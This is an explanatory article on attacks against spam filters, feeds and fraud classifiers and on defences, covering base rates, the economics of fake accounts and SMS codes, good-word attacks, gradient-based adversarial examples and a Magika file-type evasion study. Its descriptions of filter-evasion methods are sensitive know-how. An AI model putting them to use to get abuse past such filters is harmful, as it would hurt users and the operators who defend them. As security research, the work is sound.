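# How online ranking and prediction services are attacked and defended

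## Why is predicting harder when some users want the prediction to fail?

Search engines, social media feeds, mail filters, review sites and payment processors all run software that learns from people's past behaviour to judge what they do next. Ranking services put items in order for a user, such as search results, posts in a feed or restaurants by review score. Prediction services give a single item or action a score, such as the chance that an email is spam. Both learn from data that their users supply, and some users profit by supplying misleading data. Abuse means using a service against its rules to gain something at the expense of its users or operator. An attacker is a person, group or program that abuses a service and changes its behaviour to get round whatever stops it.

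The mail filter is probably the most familiar example. Google reports in *Email that keeps your private information safe*, a product page for Gmail, that its filter blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and stops more than 99.9% of spam, malware (harmful software) and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords and other private information). Even if the company's figures are accurate, a filter that stops 99.9% of bad messages at that volume lets through about 10,000 a minute.

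A feed is more complicated because it is a ranking service built from prediction services. According to Meta's description, *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, the system first gathers posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, leaving out those already flagged for breaking the rules. A lightweight model then narrows these to about 500. Further models predict what the user will do with each post, such as scroll past it, and the system turns the predictions into a relevance score and sorts by it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that X's published code similarly estimates the probability of 15 different actions per post, from likes and replies to blocks and reports, and combines them with weights.

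The third example is Stripe's fraud check. Stripe processes payments for other businesses and gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the default settings treat scores from 65 to 74 as elevated risk but let the payment through, and block payments that score 75 or more.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

The fraud check is a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, here "fraudulent" and "legitimate". Stripe's classifier uses hundreds of features, which are measured properties of a payment. They might include the amount or how many times someone has tried the same card in the past hour. The classifier learns which combinations of features go with fraud from past payments that each have a label, the recorded answer. Some labels come from businesses that refund a payment and mark it as fraudulent. After training,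 the classifier uses a new payment's features to compute a score, then compares the score with a threshold (75, in this case) to make a decision.

Such a decision can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a legitimate item that the service treats as abuse. A false negative is an abusive item that it lets through. Two ratios summarise how often each happens:

- Precision = abusive items flagged ÷ all items flagged
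- Recall = abusive items flagged ÷ all abusive items

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of abuse that gets flagged. Raising the threshold for a flag usually improves precision but lowers recall, because it tends to produce fewer false positives and more false negatives, according to Google's introductory course on machine learning.

Companies rarely publish real figures on the trade-off between catching fraud and approving legitimate charges. Stripe gave some on a since-deprecated page about its fraud tools for businesses that issue cards. When tuned to prevent fraud, the tools caught 25–30% of it, and only 10–15% of the charges they flagged were fraudulent. When tuned to approve as many charges as possible, they caught only 10–15% of the fraud, but 25–30% of the charges they flagged were fraudulent. Under both settings, most flagged charges were legitimate,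 which can happen even with well-designed tools because fraud is rare.

### When abuse is rare

Suppose a service handles 1 billion actions a day, of which 0.1%, or 1 million, are abusive. A classifier that catches 95% of the abusive actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would flag 950,000 abusive actions and about 5 million legitimate ones each day.

| | Abusive | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
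| Flagged | 950,000 | 4,995,000 | 5,945,000 |
| Not flagged | 50,000 | 994,005,000 | 994,055,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Precision is 950,000 ÷ 5,945,000, or about 16%, so about five of every six flags fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is about 99.5%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. This is why Google's course advises against judging by accuracy when one class is rare.

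Even if the classifier caught every abusive action, precision would rise only to about 17%, because false positives would still outnumber correct flags. To make half the flags correct, the operator would have to cut the share of legitimate actions wrongly flagged from 0.5% to about 0.095%. To make nine in ten correct, that share would have to fall to roughly 0.01%, or one in every 9,500 legitimate actions.

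*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is, to software that watches computers for break-ins. In its first example, a medical test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and the disease affects one person in 10,000, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The paper then considers a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson also suspected that staff who saw many false alarms would soon ignore all alarms, but his evidence came from studies of places like power stations and paper mills because nobody had run the experiment in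 computer security.

A base rate of 0.1% may be too high for payments. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported that fraud made up around 0.002% of the value of transactions in the European Economic Area in 2024, or €4.2 billion (EBA, 2025). The share of the number of payments could differ. But if one action in 50,000 were abusive, the classifier above would have a precision of about 0.4%, with more than 260 flags for each correct one.

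Wrongly flagging a user does more harm if the flag closes the account than if it only triggers an extra code by text message. False flags can make up a large share of all flags whenever the target is rare, as in hospital screening for an uncommon disease. Unlike a disease, however, attackers can study the detector and change their behavior to avoid it.

### The assumption that attackers break

Machine learning ordinarily assumes that the items a classifier is used on will come from the same distribution as the items it trained on, meaning the same kinds of thing in about the same proportions. This is close to true for many tasks, such as identifying birds, because birds do not change their plumage in response to the classifier.

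Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that nearly all learning methods of the time assumed that the data did not depend on what the analyst did. Spammers violate that assumption by adapting to the filters. Early spam filters, which weighed the words in a message, worked well at first. Then spammers began to pad their emails with innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Engineers adjusted the filters to spot these tricks, and the spammers moved on to others. In symbols, a classifier C is trained on items x, but once C is in use, the attacker replaces each abusive x with an altered version A(x), chosen because C lets it through, so A changes whenever C does.

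Engineers have methods for handling data that shift over time, a problem they call concept drift. *Trident* (2026), a paper on detecting malware, describes the main one, in which experts periodically label a batch of new samples and engineers retrain the classifier on them. This works, but it takes a lot of time and expert labour. Dalvi and colleagues argued that methods for drift allow for data changing over time but not for the classifier causing the change. A shop that forecasts demand for winter coats can retrain its model every year without customers buying fewer coats in response, whereas retraining a spam filter may itself cause the next change in spam. Some attackers start adapting before they release their product. *Trident* cites research which found that malware developers often submit early versions to public detection tools.

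A good test result can therefore mislead. Engineers normally test a classifier on past data held out of its training. That data shows how attackers behaved before they encountered the new classifier, so the result is weak evidence of how well it will work once they can respond to it.

Stein, Chen and Mangla, three Facebook engineers, observed in *Facebook Immune System* (2011), a paper on the software that checked actions on the site for abuse, that in most learning problems the people who produce the pattern are glad for the machine to learn it, or at least don't mind. Someone typing a query into a search engine, for example, wants better results and may even give hints. An attacker also produces a pattern, but works to hide it. Web page owners may work against a search engine too, and Dalvi and colleagues had already listed web search among the arms races, with site owners manipulating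 pages and links to rise in the results. The same service can therefore learn from both cooperative and hostile users, often without its operators knowing which are which.

### Four difficulties in training a classifier against abuse

Freeman (2018), in *You Can't Just Turn the Crank*, a talk about his work on abuse at Facebook, calls fighting abuse with machine learning "anything but a textbook process", although he concedes that the problem looks ideal for it, with lots of data, lots of features and a yes-or-no answer. There are four main difficulties, and attackers cause most of them.

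Training data about attacks, such as a collection of phishing pages, goes out of date quickly, whereas labelled bird photographs stay useful for decades. According to Google's security whitepaper for its Workspace products, 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. Many new attacks are variations on recent ones, so frequent retraining on fresh examples helps a lot. But a retrained model may no longer catch old tricks, which attackers can then reuse. Freeman listed how to keep a model from "forgetting the past" among his practical questions.

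Trustworthy labels are scarce because attackers imitate honest users, and a well-written fake review can fool a human judge as easily as a program. Defenders can set traps that only an attacker would touch. These yield clean examples of abuse, but possibly not the kind that the real service suffers. Blocking also removes evidence. Cardholders don't complain about fraudulent payments that never went through, so a service that blocks every suspicious payment can't find out which ones were fraudulent. Stripe alters the reported risk score on a small subset of payments to measure its current models and gather data for future ones.

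Even with perfect information about who did what, people disagree about what counts as abuse. Stein and colleagues used a working definition of spam as anything the receiver did not ask for and does not want, but noted that a message considered normal in one region can be an intrusion in another. A person's tastes also change over time. Many people report a newsletter as spam years after signing up for it, and a filter that takes those reports literally will wrongly learn that the newsletter is spam. Putting an unsubscribe button beside the spam button helps because people can then stop the newsletter without reporting it.

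Some services also have very little data for detecting attacks. An email's text, links and attachments offer many possible features, but a view of an online video does little more than add one to a counter, and a sudden jump in views may come from fraud or a hit song. Defenders then use details such as the device, the network address and the order of a user's actions to look for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users. This method needs no examples of past attacks, but Axelsson noted that a patient attacker can train such a system to treat his activities as normal.

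### Where the abuse comes from

Unwanted messages that look alike may come from very different senders. Stein and colleagues traced the threats on Facebook to three root causes and gave each its own remedy.

Fake accounts misrepresent who is behind them, and one attacker often runs many. Facebook deleted them. A compromised account belongs to a real person, but an attacker has taken control of it, usually through phishing or malware. Deleting it would punish the victim, so Facebook locked the attacker out and returned the account to its owner. The third group, which the engineers called "creepers", are real people who bother others, for instance by sending friend requests to many strangers. Many didn't realize they were bothering anyone, so Facebook taught them how to use the site. The engineers reported that this substantially reduced unwanted friend requests.

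The causes also differ in the signals they give a classifier. Fake accounts tend to be new and to lack trusted connections. They are new partly because Facebook kept finding and disabling them, so account age can be a useful feature because of the defence already in place. A compromised account has a real history and real friends. If malware operates it from the owner's computer, even the network address matches the owner's.

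Nuisance users cause trouble without trying to evade filters, so their abuse can be easy to detect even at high volume. Chain letters on Facebook could grow to between 1% and 5% of all communication on the site within minutes, yet simple methods that match nearly identical texts worked well against them. The engineers thought this was mainly because chain letters are not adversarial in the way phishing is. People who pass on a chain letter don't reword it to slip past a filter.

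Attackers who adapt do so in three broad ways. Evasion means changing an abusive item or behaviour so that a trained classifier lets it through, as spammers do when they misspell a telltale word. Poisoning means feeding a service false data or feedback so that it learns the wrong thing, for example by reporting honest messages as spam. Ranking manipulation means faking the signs of popularity or quality that a ranking service counts, as when an attacker's fake accounts all "like" the same page to push it up. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) distinguishes evasion, which targets a model already in use, from poisoning, which targets a model while it is learning. Ranking manipulation can do both at once, since a fake "like" may raise a post today and also enter the data from which the feed learns what people enjoy.

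## What do attackers gain, and what does an attack cost them?

A spammer who wants to sell counterfeit pills on a social network needs accounts to post from, network addresses to register them from, a website and a way to take card payments. The spammer can buy or rent nearly all of this from other people. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) describes an underground market whose sellers specialise in hosting, hacked computers, ready-made accounts or answers to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. Text-message scammers have suppliers too. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists data brokers, whose records help them pick victims, and services that send bulk texts for ordinary businesses.

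Thomas and colleagues cite estimates that programmes paying spammers a commission on sales took in $12 million to $92 million, and sellers of fake antivirus software $5 million to $116 million, over the life of their operations. Some attackers aren't after money. A government that runs fake accounts to sway an election may accept a loss on every account, in which case only its budget limits the attack.

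### When an account pays for itself

For an attacker who does want money, a fake account is worth buying only if its expected earnings before the service removes it exceed its price. Let p be the price, m the number of messages the account sends in an hour, v the average earnings per message and T the average number of hours an account survives. The attacker makes a profit if

m × v × T > p

As an illustration, suppose an account costs 10 cents and sends 100 messages an hour, each of which earns a hundredth of a cent. The account earns 1 cent an hour, so accounts must last 10 hours on average for the attacker to break even. If the service removes nine out of ten accounts immediately but the tenth lasts 100 hours, the attacker still breaks even.

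A service can therefore make abuse unprofitable without catching all of it. In this example, limiting each new account to 10 messages an hour would raise the break-even time from 10 hours to 100, as would raising the account price to $1. If the service removed accounts after five hours on average, the attacker would lose 5 cents on each. Real attackers also pay for labour and websites, so they need to earn somewhat more than the formula implies.

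### The price of a text message

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone, on the theory that a real phone belongs to a real person. Sellers get around this by using "SIM farms", which hold thousands of SIM cards (the chips that give a phone its number), and selling the codes that arrive. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues studied this trade in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), using a price index they run at Cambridge.

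The team found 17 sellers and ranked them by web traffic. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index uses four of the ten largest at any one time, although its *Methodology* page gives the number as five. A script collects each seller's price and stock for every combination of country and platform, covering over 500 platforms. The index then averages the prices, giving more weight to sellers with more codes in stock.

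The table shows average prices from July 2024 to July 2025 and how long an account would need to survive to earn back the price, assuming it earns 1 cent an hour, as in the example above, and the code is its only cost.

| Country of the number | Average price of a code | Hours to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 493 |
| Australia | $3.24 | 324 |
| United States | $0.26 | 26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 10 |
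| Russia | $0.08 | 8 |

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. The same spammer would need about 20 days to recover the cost of a Japanese number, compared with a working day for a Russian one. But an attacker can often buy the cheaper number, because most users of a site like Facebook can't see where an account was registered.

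Prices also differ by platform. On average, a code costs 8 cents for Meta or Shopify, 10 cents for X or Instagram and 12 cents for Amazon, but 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. One SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover the card's cost by selling codes for the apps in highest demand, then sell codes for the rest cheaply, so a low price doesn't necessarily mean a platform's own checks are weak. According to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025), co-author Jon Roozenbeek thought stricter vetting might explain the higher prices for messaging apps.

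Demand also seems to affect prices. The researchers studied eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no such link on platforms like Facebook and Instagram. They attribute the difference to Telegram and WhatsApp accounts showing a phone number, so anyone posing as a local voter needs a local one. This fits the pattern, but the index records prices and stock, not buyers, so it can't confirm that influence campaigns caused the rise. One seller, SMSPVA, told Reuters that its customers include software testers, marketers and people protecting their privacy. The index also wouldn't capture governments that run their own SIM cards.

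The advertised price can also be well below the real one. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. Much of the gap came from the type of phone number. Platforms now block many virtual numbers, which companies rent out in bulk over the internet, whereas a number from a physical SIM card looks like any customer's. If a buyer had to pay the US average of 26 cents for every attempt, including failures, each success would cost about $1.24 from the first seller and at most 29 cents from the second.

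A successful code only opens the account. WhatsApp told Reuters that it also screens users with "technical and behavioral signals". The index measures part of p in the profit condition, but not T, the time an account survives.

### When Twitter wiped out the sellers' stock

For a 2013 study, Thomas and colleagues bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts, with Twitter's permission, from 27 sellers over ten months, at a median price of 4 cents each. They trained a classifier on the traces that each seller's software left during registration, ran it on a year of sign-ups, and found several million fake accounts. In a typical active month, the 27 sellers had registered 10–20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam, and 60% at the peak. The researchers estimated the sellers' revenue from these accounts at between $127,000 and $459,000 for the year, far less than spammers themselves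 could make.

Verified accounts also cost more. The accounts the researchers bought cost an average of $47 per thousand with a confirmed email address and $30 without one. Sellers asked 45 cents to $1.50 for a phone-verified Facebook account and 10 cents for an unverified one, but the researchers did not have permission to buy these and check that they were genuine. A phone verification alone cost 10 to 25 cents, so a US number was no cheaper for an attacker to buy in 2025.

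Twitter then disabled an estimated 95% of the fake accounts that the 27 sellers had registered. The team immediately ordered 14,067 more from the ten sellers with the largest stocks, and 90% were already disabled when they arrived. One large shop posted a notice that it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. But two weeks later, only 54% of a further 6,879 accounts were disabled.

List prices barely moved, but this understates the damage. If nine accounts in ten don't work and the seller won't replace them, a buyer pays ten times as much for each working one. By the same calculation, buyers were still paying about twice the usual price per working account two weeks later. This effect was hard to sustain. Vern Paxson, one of the researchers, told Krebs on Security (2013) that the team would have to keep buying accounts to keep the classifier current, because sellers "change things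 slightly and our signatures no longer match".

### Cheap labour and CAPTCHAs

Twitter also showed a CAPTCHA when several registrations came from one network address. Sellers avoided most of these by using fresh addresses. They failed 92% of the CAPTCHAs they did face, but still registered thousands of accounts. Other attackers paid people to solve the puzzles. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, investigated this trade as both customers and hired workers.

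The attacker's software sent a picture of distorted letters to a solving service, a worker typed the answer, and the service sent it back. The median wait was 14 seconds. Seven of the eight services that Motoyama and colleagues tested got 86–89% of their answers right. Customers paid between $1 and $20 per thousand answers. Workers' pay fell from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to around 75 cents in 2010, as recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to countries such as Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam.

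Software was less of a threat than paid workers at the time. The owner of one solving service, who had tried software, called it "a big waste of time". A website can change its CAPTCHA quickly, and the attacker must then build a new solver, whereas in most contests of this kind the attacker invents new variations and the defender has to recognise them. Motoyama and colleagues supposed that a solver cost $10,000 to build and was right 30% of the time. It would need about 65 million attempts to become cheaper than workers who charged 50 cents per thousand answers, and the website would probably have changed its puzzle long before then.

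General-purpose AI models that can read images weaken this argument, since an attacker can use one model on many kinds of puzzle instead of having a solver built for each. But when human answers cost $1 per thousand, even a free and perfect solver would save only a tenth of a cent per puzzle.

A recent test suggests that CAPTCHAs now add a step to bulk registration without preventing it. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) report the test in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*. Working for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, the team tried to register accounts automatically on seven platforms in late 2025. TikTok and YouTube let their program register without a CAPTCHA. X and Instagram usually required one, which the program often sent to an outside solving service. Facebook and Bluesky did better by suspending the new accounts immediately.

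### Why a scarce supplier is a good target

Attackers can easily replace accounts and CAPTCHA answers, so cutting off one seller does them little lasting harm. Losing a supplier costs an attacker the price of a replacement plus the income lost while finding one. The best target for defenders is therefore a supplier that many attackers use and few others could replace.

Around 2010, the spam trade relied on a few banks to process its payments. Researchers bought medicines, herbal remedies, replica watches and software from sites that spam advertised, and recorded who handled each stage of the sale. They got payment details for 76 purchases, which only 13 banks had processed. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by the volume of spam.

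Spammers could quickly replace everything except the bank accounts they used to accept card payments. A web address cost under a dollar in bulk, and there were thousands of hosting companies. Opening a new account for card payments took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly take spammers as customers. The researchers kept buying for another four months, and although many sellers switched banks in that time, only one bank was new to the list. The researchers proposed that the banks that issue cards to Western shoppers refuse certain payments to the banks on the list. A few test purchases could keep the list up to date faster than spammers could open new accounts.

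Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) welcomed the research but doubted that closing the banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and much of their email didn't sell anything directly. It did report one early result, which was that the parent company of a Latvian bank on the list confirmed it had dropped the customer in question.

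The Cambridge team sees SIM cards as a similar choke point, since good fake accounts need physical ones. In April 2025 the UK became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms. That October, police in several countries broke up a network that rented out phone numbers. They seized about 1,200 devices and 40,000 SIM cards, according to TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart*. The network's 49 million fake accounts work out to about 1,200 per seized card, although it may have used up many more cards over the years. *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025), a statement from Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, puts the losses of over 3,000 victims at several million euros.

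People who sell fake engagement mostly take cryptocurrency, so banks may matter less to them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid ten sellers and could trace only four of the payments to the seller. They could follow the other six only as far as the pooled funds of two payment companies. Ten payments are too few to establish a pattern, but these companies could replace banks as the scarce supplier.

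### What AI has and hasn't made cheaper

AI has made content cheaper to produce. In the same experiment, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system in which one AI model wrote posts, others made pictures and videos, and ordinary automation software published the results from fake accounts on every platform in the study. Once set up, it ran without human intervention. For €10, an attacker could generate thousands of images or hundreds of videos.

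Prices for the accounts that publish this content rose on all the platforms for which the team had earlier figures, though most accounts still cost only a few cents. Five weeks after the team bought likes, comments and other engagement, the platforms had removed an average of 50% of the accounts that delivered it, up from 13% in 2024. The share ranged from 4% on TikTok to 96% on the Russian network VKontakte. The price of a standard package of fake engagement fell on Facebook, TikTok and VKontakte but rose on X, where €10 could still buy 156,000 views.

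However, these were cheap accounts bought in bulk, and AI may help more expensive ones in ways that aren't reflected in prices. If AI makes an account's messages more persuasive, each message earns more, and if it makes the account look more human, the account may last longer. For the same report, Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, compared older fake accounts with those active in 2024 and 2025. The newer accounts posted less and more often left relevant comments under posts by journalists and influencers, where real people would see them. Cyabra did not measure how long such accounts survive or what they earn, so it is unclear how much AI has raised the return on an account.

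## How do attackers get past a filter, and how sophisticated are they?

A spammer who has bought accounts and network addresses still has to get messages past the filter. Evasion is easiest to understand in the spam filters of the early 2000s, many of which gave each word a weight and added up the weights.

### Adding harmless words

The most popular design, the naive Bayes filter, compares how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail:

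weight = log₂(share of spam with the word ÷ share of legitimate mail with the word)

A word four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail gets a weight of +2, and a word four times as common in legitimate mail as in spam gets −2. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The table gives invented figures for six words.

| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Weight |
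|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 8% | 0.5% | +4 |
| discount | 12% | 3% | +2 |
| order | 12% | 6% | +1 |
| meeting | 1% | 4% | −2 |
| attached | 2% | 8% | −2 |
| thanks | 5% | 10% | −1 |

Suppose the threshold is 3. An advert containing the first three words scores 7, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds the last three words, the score falls to 2 and the advert gets through, although the offer hasn't changed. If half of all mail is spam, a score of 2 still means odds of 4 to 1 that the message is spam, but the filter blocks only messages with odds above 8 to 1. A lower threshold would block more legitimate mail.

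Spammers were already using this trick, the "good word" attack, when Lowd and Meek measured how well it worked in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but sets them jointly to fit the labels as well as possible. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

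A spammer with no access to the filter has to guess which words will help a message get through. Random dictionary words backfired because so many spammers had used them as padding that they had become a sign of spam. Common English words helped, but it took roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. The best guesses were words common in ordinary writing but rare in spam. When these were drawn from the most suitable of four public text collections, 112 were enough to get past the naive Bayes filter and 149 were enough to get past the other filter.

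### What test messages reveal

A spammer can do better by opening a mailbox on the service, sending messages to it and seeing which ones arrive. Most of these tests reveal little, since a message far above the threshold stays blocked whichever word the spammer adds. A message that is only just blocked is much more informative, because if adding one word lets it through, that word must have a negative weight. Lowd and Meek's program therefore found a borderline message first, then tried adding words to it. A slower version also worked out which of these words had the strongest effect.

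The table shows how many added words got half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the words | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Test for helpful words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Test for the most helpful words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two, missing 31% less spam when both wrongly blocked the same share of legitimate mail. But its accuracy came partly from putting large weights on particular words, and an attacker who found those words needed only nine of them to get spam past it.

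Whether so many tests are worthwhile depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages were worth sending to get 10 million adverts delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

In a second paper, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), they asked how many tests an attacker needs to disguise a particular message with as few changes as possible. Trying every combination of 1,000 candidate words would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tests. They proved that an attacker can do far better against any linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of a message's features with a threshold. If each feature is either present or absent, as words are, the attacker can always find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of tests grows only polynomially, or roughly as a fixed power of the number of features, whereas trying every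 combination doubles the number of tests with each extra word.

The method starts with a legitimate message that passes the filter and treats it as a heavily altered version of the spam. It undoes any unnecessary change, and replaces two changes with one whenever the message would still pass. It stops when it can do neither.

The result never has more than twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose a passing version existed with fewer than half as many changes. Together, they would have to lower the score about as much as the current changes do, so the best of them would lower it more than the two weakest current changes combined. The method could then have swapped those two for that one, and wouldn't have stopped.

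Evading a filter is much easier than reconstructing it, and an attacker only needs to evade it. Lowd and Meek showed that even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

In the experiments, the disguises were never more than 50% longer than the minimum. Using the 1,000 most common English words, the method typically took about 25,000 tests against the naive Bayes filter and 10,000 against the maximum entropy filter. A computer can easily produce that many messages, but a mail service would easily notice 25,000 variations on one advert arriving at one mailbox. The experiments also assumed a clear and immediate verdict on every test. Real services can delay their response, and the first layers of Facebook's spam system are partly meant to stop this sort of mass testing. Attackers can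 sometimes test elsewhere, as malware developers do with public detection tools.

Lowd and Meek considered several defences against good words. A filter could give random wrong answers to confuse anyone testing it, but an attacker can repeat each test and average the results. The filter could also look for lists of unrelated words, but an attacker can work the words into plausible text. They mentioned that a language model could write such text automatically. This was an advanced idea in 2005, but generating the text now costs almost nothing.

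The researchers found only one effective defence, frequent retraining. When attackers used word lists from the test messages, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. After retraining on 5,000 disguised messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The researchers tested only one round of attack and retraining, and they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers find new words.

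### Following the gradient

Many newer classifiers are neural networks, where the effect of one word depends on the others, so they have no fixed list of good words to discover. But an attacker with a copy of the network can calculate its gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For a score s, an input x and a small change δ,

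s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + ∇s(x) · δ

where ∇s(x) is the gradient. For a filter that adds up word weights, the gradient is just the list of weights, so "meeting" in the earlier table has a gradient of −2. For a neural network, the gradient acts like a list of weights that holds only near the current input. The attacker makes the change that lowers the score most, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Engineers train networks with much the same calculation, except that they adjust the network to reduce its mistakes, whereas the attacker adjusts the input to cause one.

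An adversarial example is an input altered so that a neural network misclassifies it. In a photograph, the changes can be too small for a person to see. An attacker without a copy of the network can train a substitute on similar data, find an input that the substitute misclassifies, and try it on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it can work because networks trained for the same task often make similar mistakes.

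### What real attackers seem to do

Researchers have published many gradient attacks, but people who defend real services don't seem very worried about them. At a research seminar in July 2022, some attendees from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), a team that included researchers at Meta and the security company Norton, set out to check this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They first looked in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, and found none that involved adversarial examples.

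Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to classify web pages. In July 2022, the detector couldn't confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which were passed to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The team attributes most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers couldn't have predicted, so many of these pages may not have been designed to evade it. They also examined 100 "evasive" pages by hand and found simple tricks that attackers had used for decades. For example, a detector that recognises a bank by its logo may miss a page that leaves the logo out.

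These pages are a biased sample because the experts saw only those on which the detector was uncertain. A successful gradient attack would make the detector confidently wrong, so the page would never reach the experts. The study therefore shows that old tricks can still make a modern detector uncertain, but it can't be used to estimate how often attackers use better ones.

The team's other evidence came from a contest. Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) announced it for August and September of that year. In one part, contestants altered phishing pages to get them past detectors built by the security company CUJO AI. The altered pages had to look the same as the originals. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), the organisers added this part so that more people could compete, since web pages are easier to alter than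 malicious programs. Contestants could submit test pages but couldn't look inside the detectors, and the rules rewarded those who used the fewest tests.

The winning team used 320 tests and the third-placed team used 608. Apruzzese and colleagues found that both had relied entirely on their own expertise. Of the leading teams, the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. An attacker who wants to start making money soon might well prefer the third-placed team's approach, even though it took nearly twice as many tests.

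Academic studies mostly overlook this cost. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacking machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort. This omission matters because finding an adversarial example may be cheap. They quote a comment that the main expense is engineering a tool that can produce many different attacks without obvious "watermarks", the shared traces that let a defender block them all.

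The paper's evidence does not fully support its title. On whether real attackers compute gradients, the team wrote in its slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)", and acknowledged on its poster that maybe some do. Investigators usually see only the finished phishing page, which may not reveal how the attacker chose the changes, so the team calls for better forensic methods.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that looks for intrusions in network traffic, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese for this, so it isn't independent support. It also explains that such attacks would be hard because outsiders normally can't see the model or send it test queries, and because the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker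 can't freely change just one.

### Thirteen bytes in a Gmail attachment

These obstacles disappear when a company publishes the model it uses. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found such a case at Google, where most of them worked. Running every malware scanner on every Gmail attachment would be too slow, so Gmail first identifies each file's type, then sends the file to a specialised scanner. One of the programs that identify the type is a neural network called Magika, and Gmail was using the same version that Google had released publicly.

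The researchers targeted Magika, the model that identifies file types, rather than the malware scanners. They altered files so that Magika would misidentify them, which could send a malicious PDF, for instance, to a scanner meant for Windows programs. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. They used the model's gradient to look for the most useful bytes to change among those that don't affect how the file works, such as comments. Changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases across seven common file types, including PDFs, Word documents and ZIP archives, and with more changes the attack always worked.

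However, the 90% applies to Magika, and Gmail has other defences. With Gmail's permission, the researchers demonstrated the complete attack by sending a single malicious PDF to their own account. They had picked one that popular antivirus programs already missed. They also had to get round simpler checks, including one based on the file's name, and their method could stop some recipients' computers from opening the file. The study shows that an attacker could get malware through Gmail this way, but not how often such attacks would succeed.

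Using a private version of Magika would give Gmail only limited protection. When the researchers retrained the network from a different random starting point, the success rate of attacks that changed 10 bytes fell from about 90% to 35%. But an attacker could recover most of that loss by training several substitute networks and looking for changes that fooled them all. With enough computing power, the same method also worked against versions that used a different network design or read different parts of the file.

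They also tried adversarial training, the standard way to make a model robust, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. Training against changes of 10 bytes lowered Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 bytes lowered it below 90%. An attacker who changed more bytes than the training covered still succeeded almost every time.

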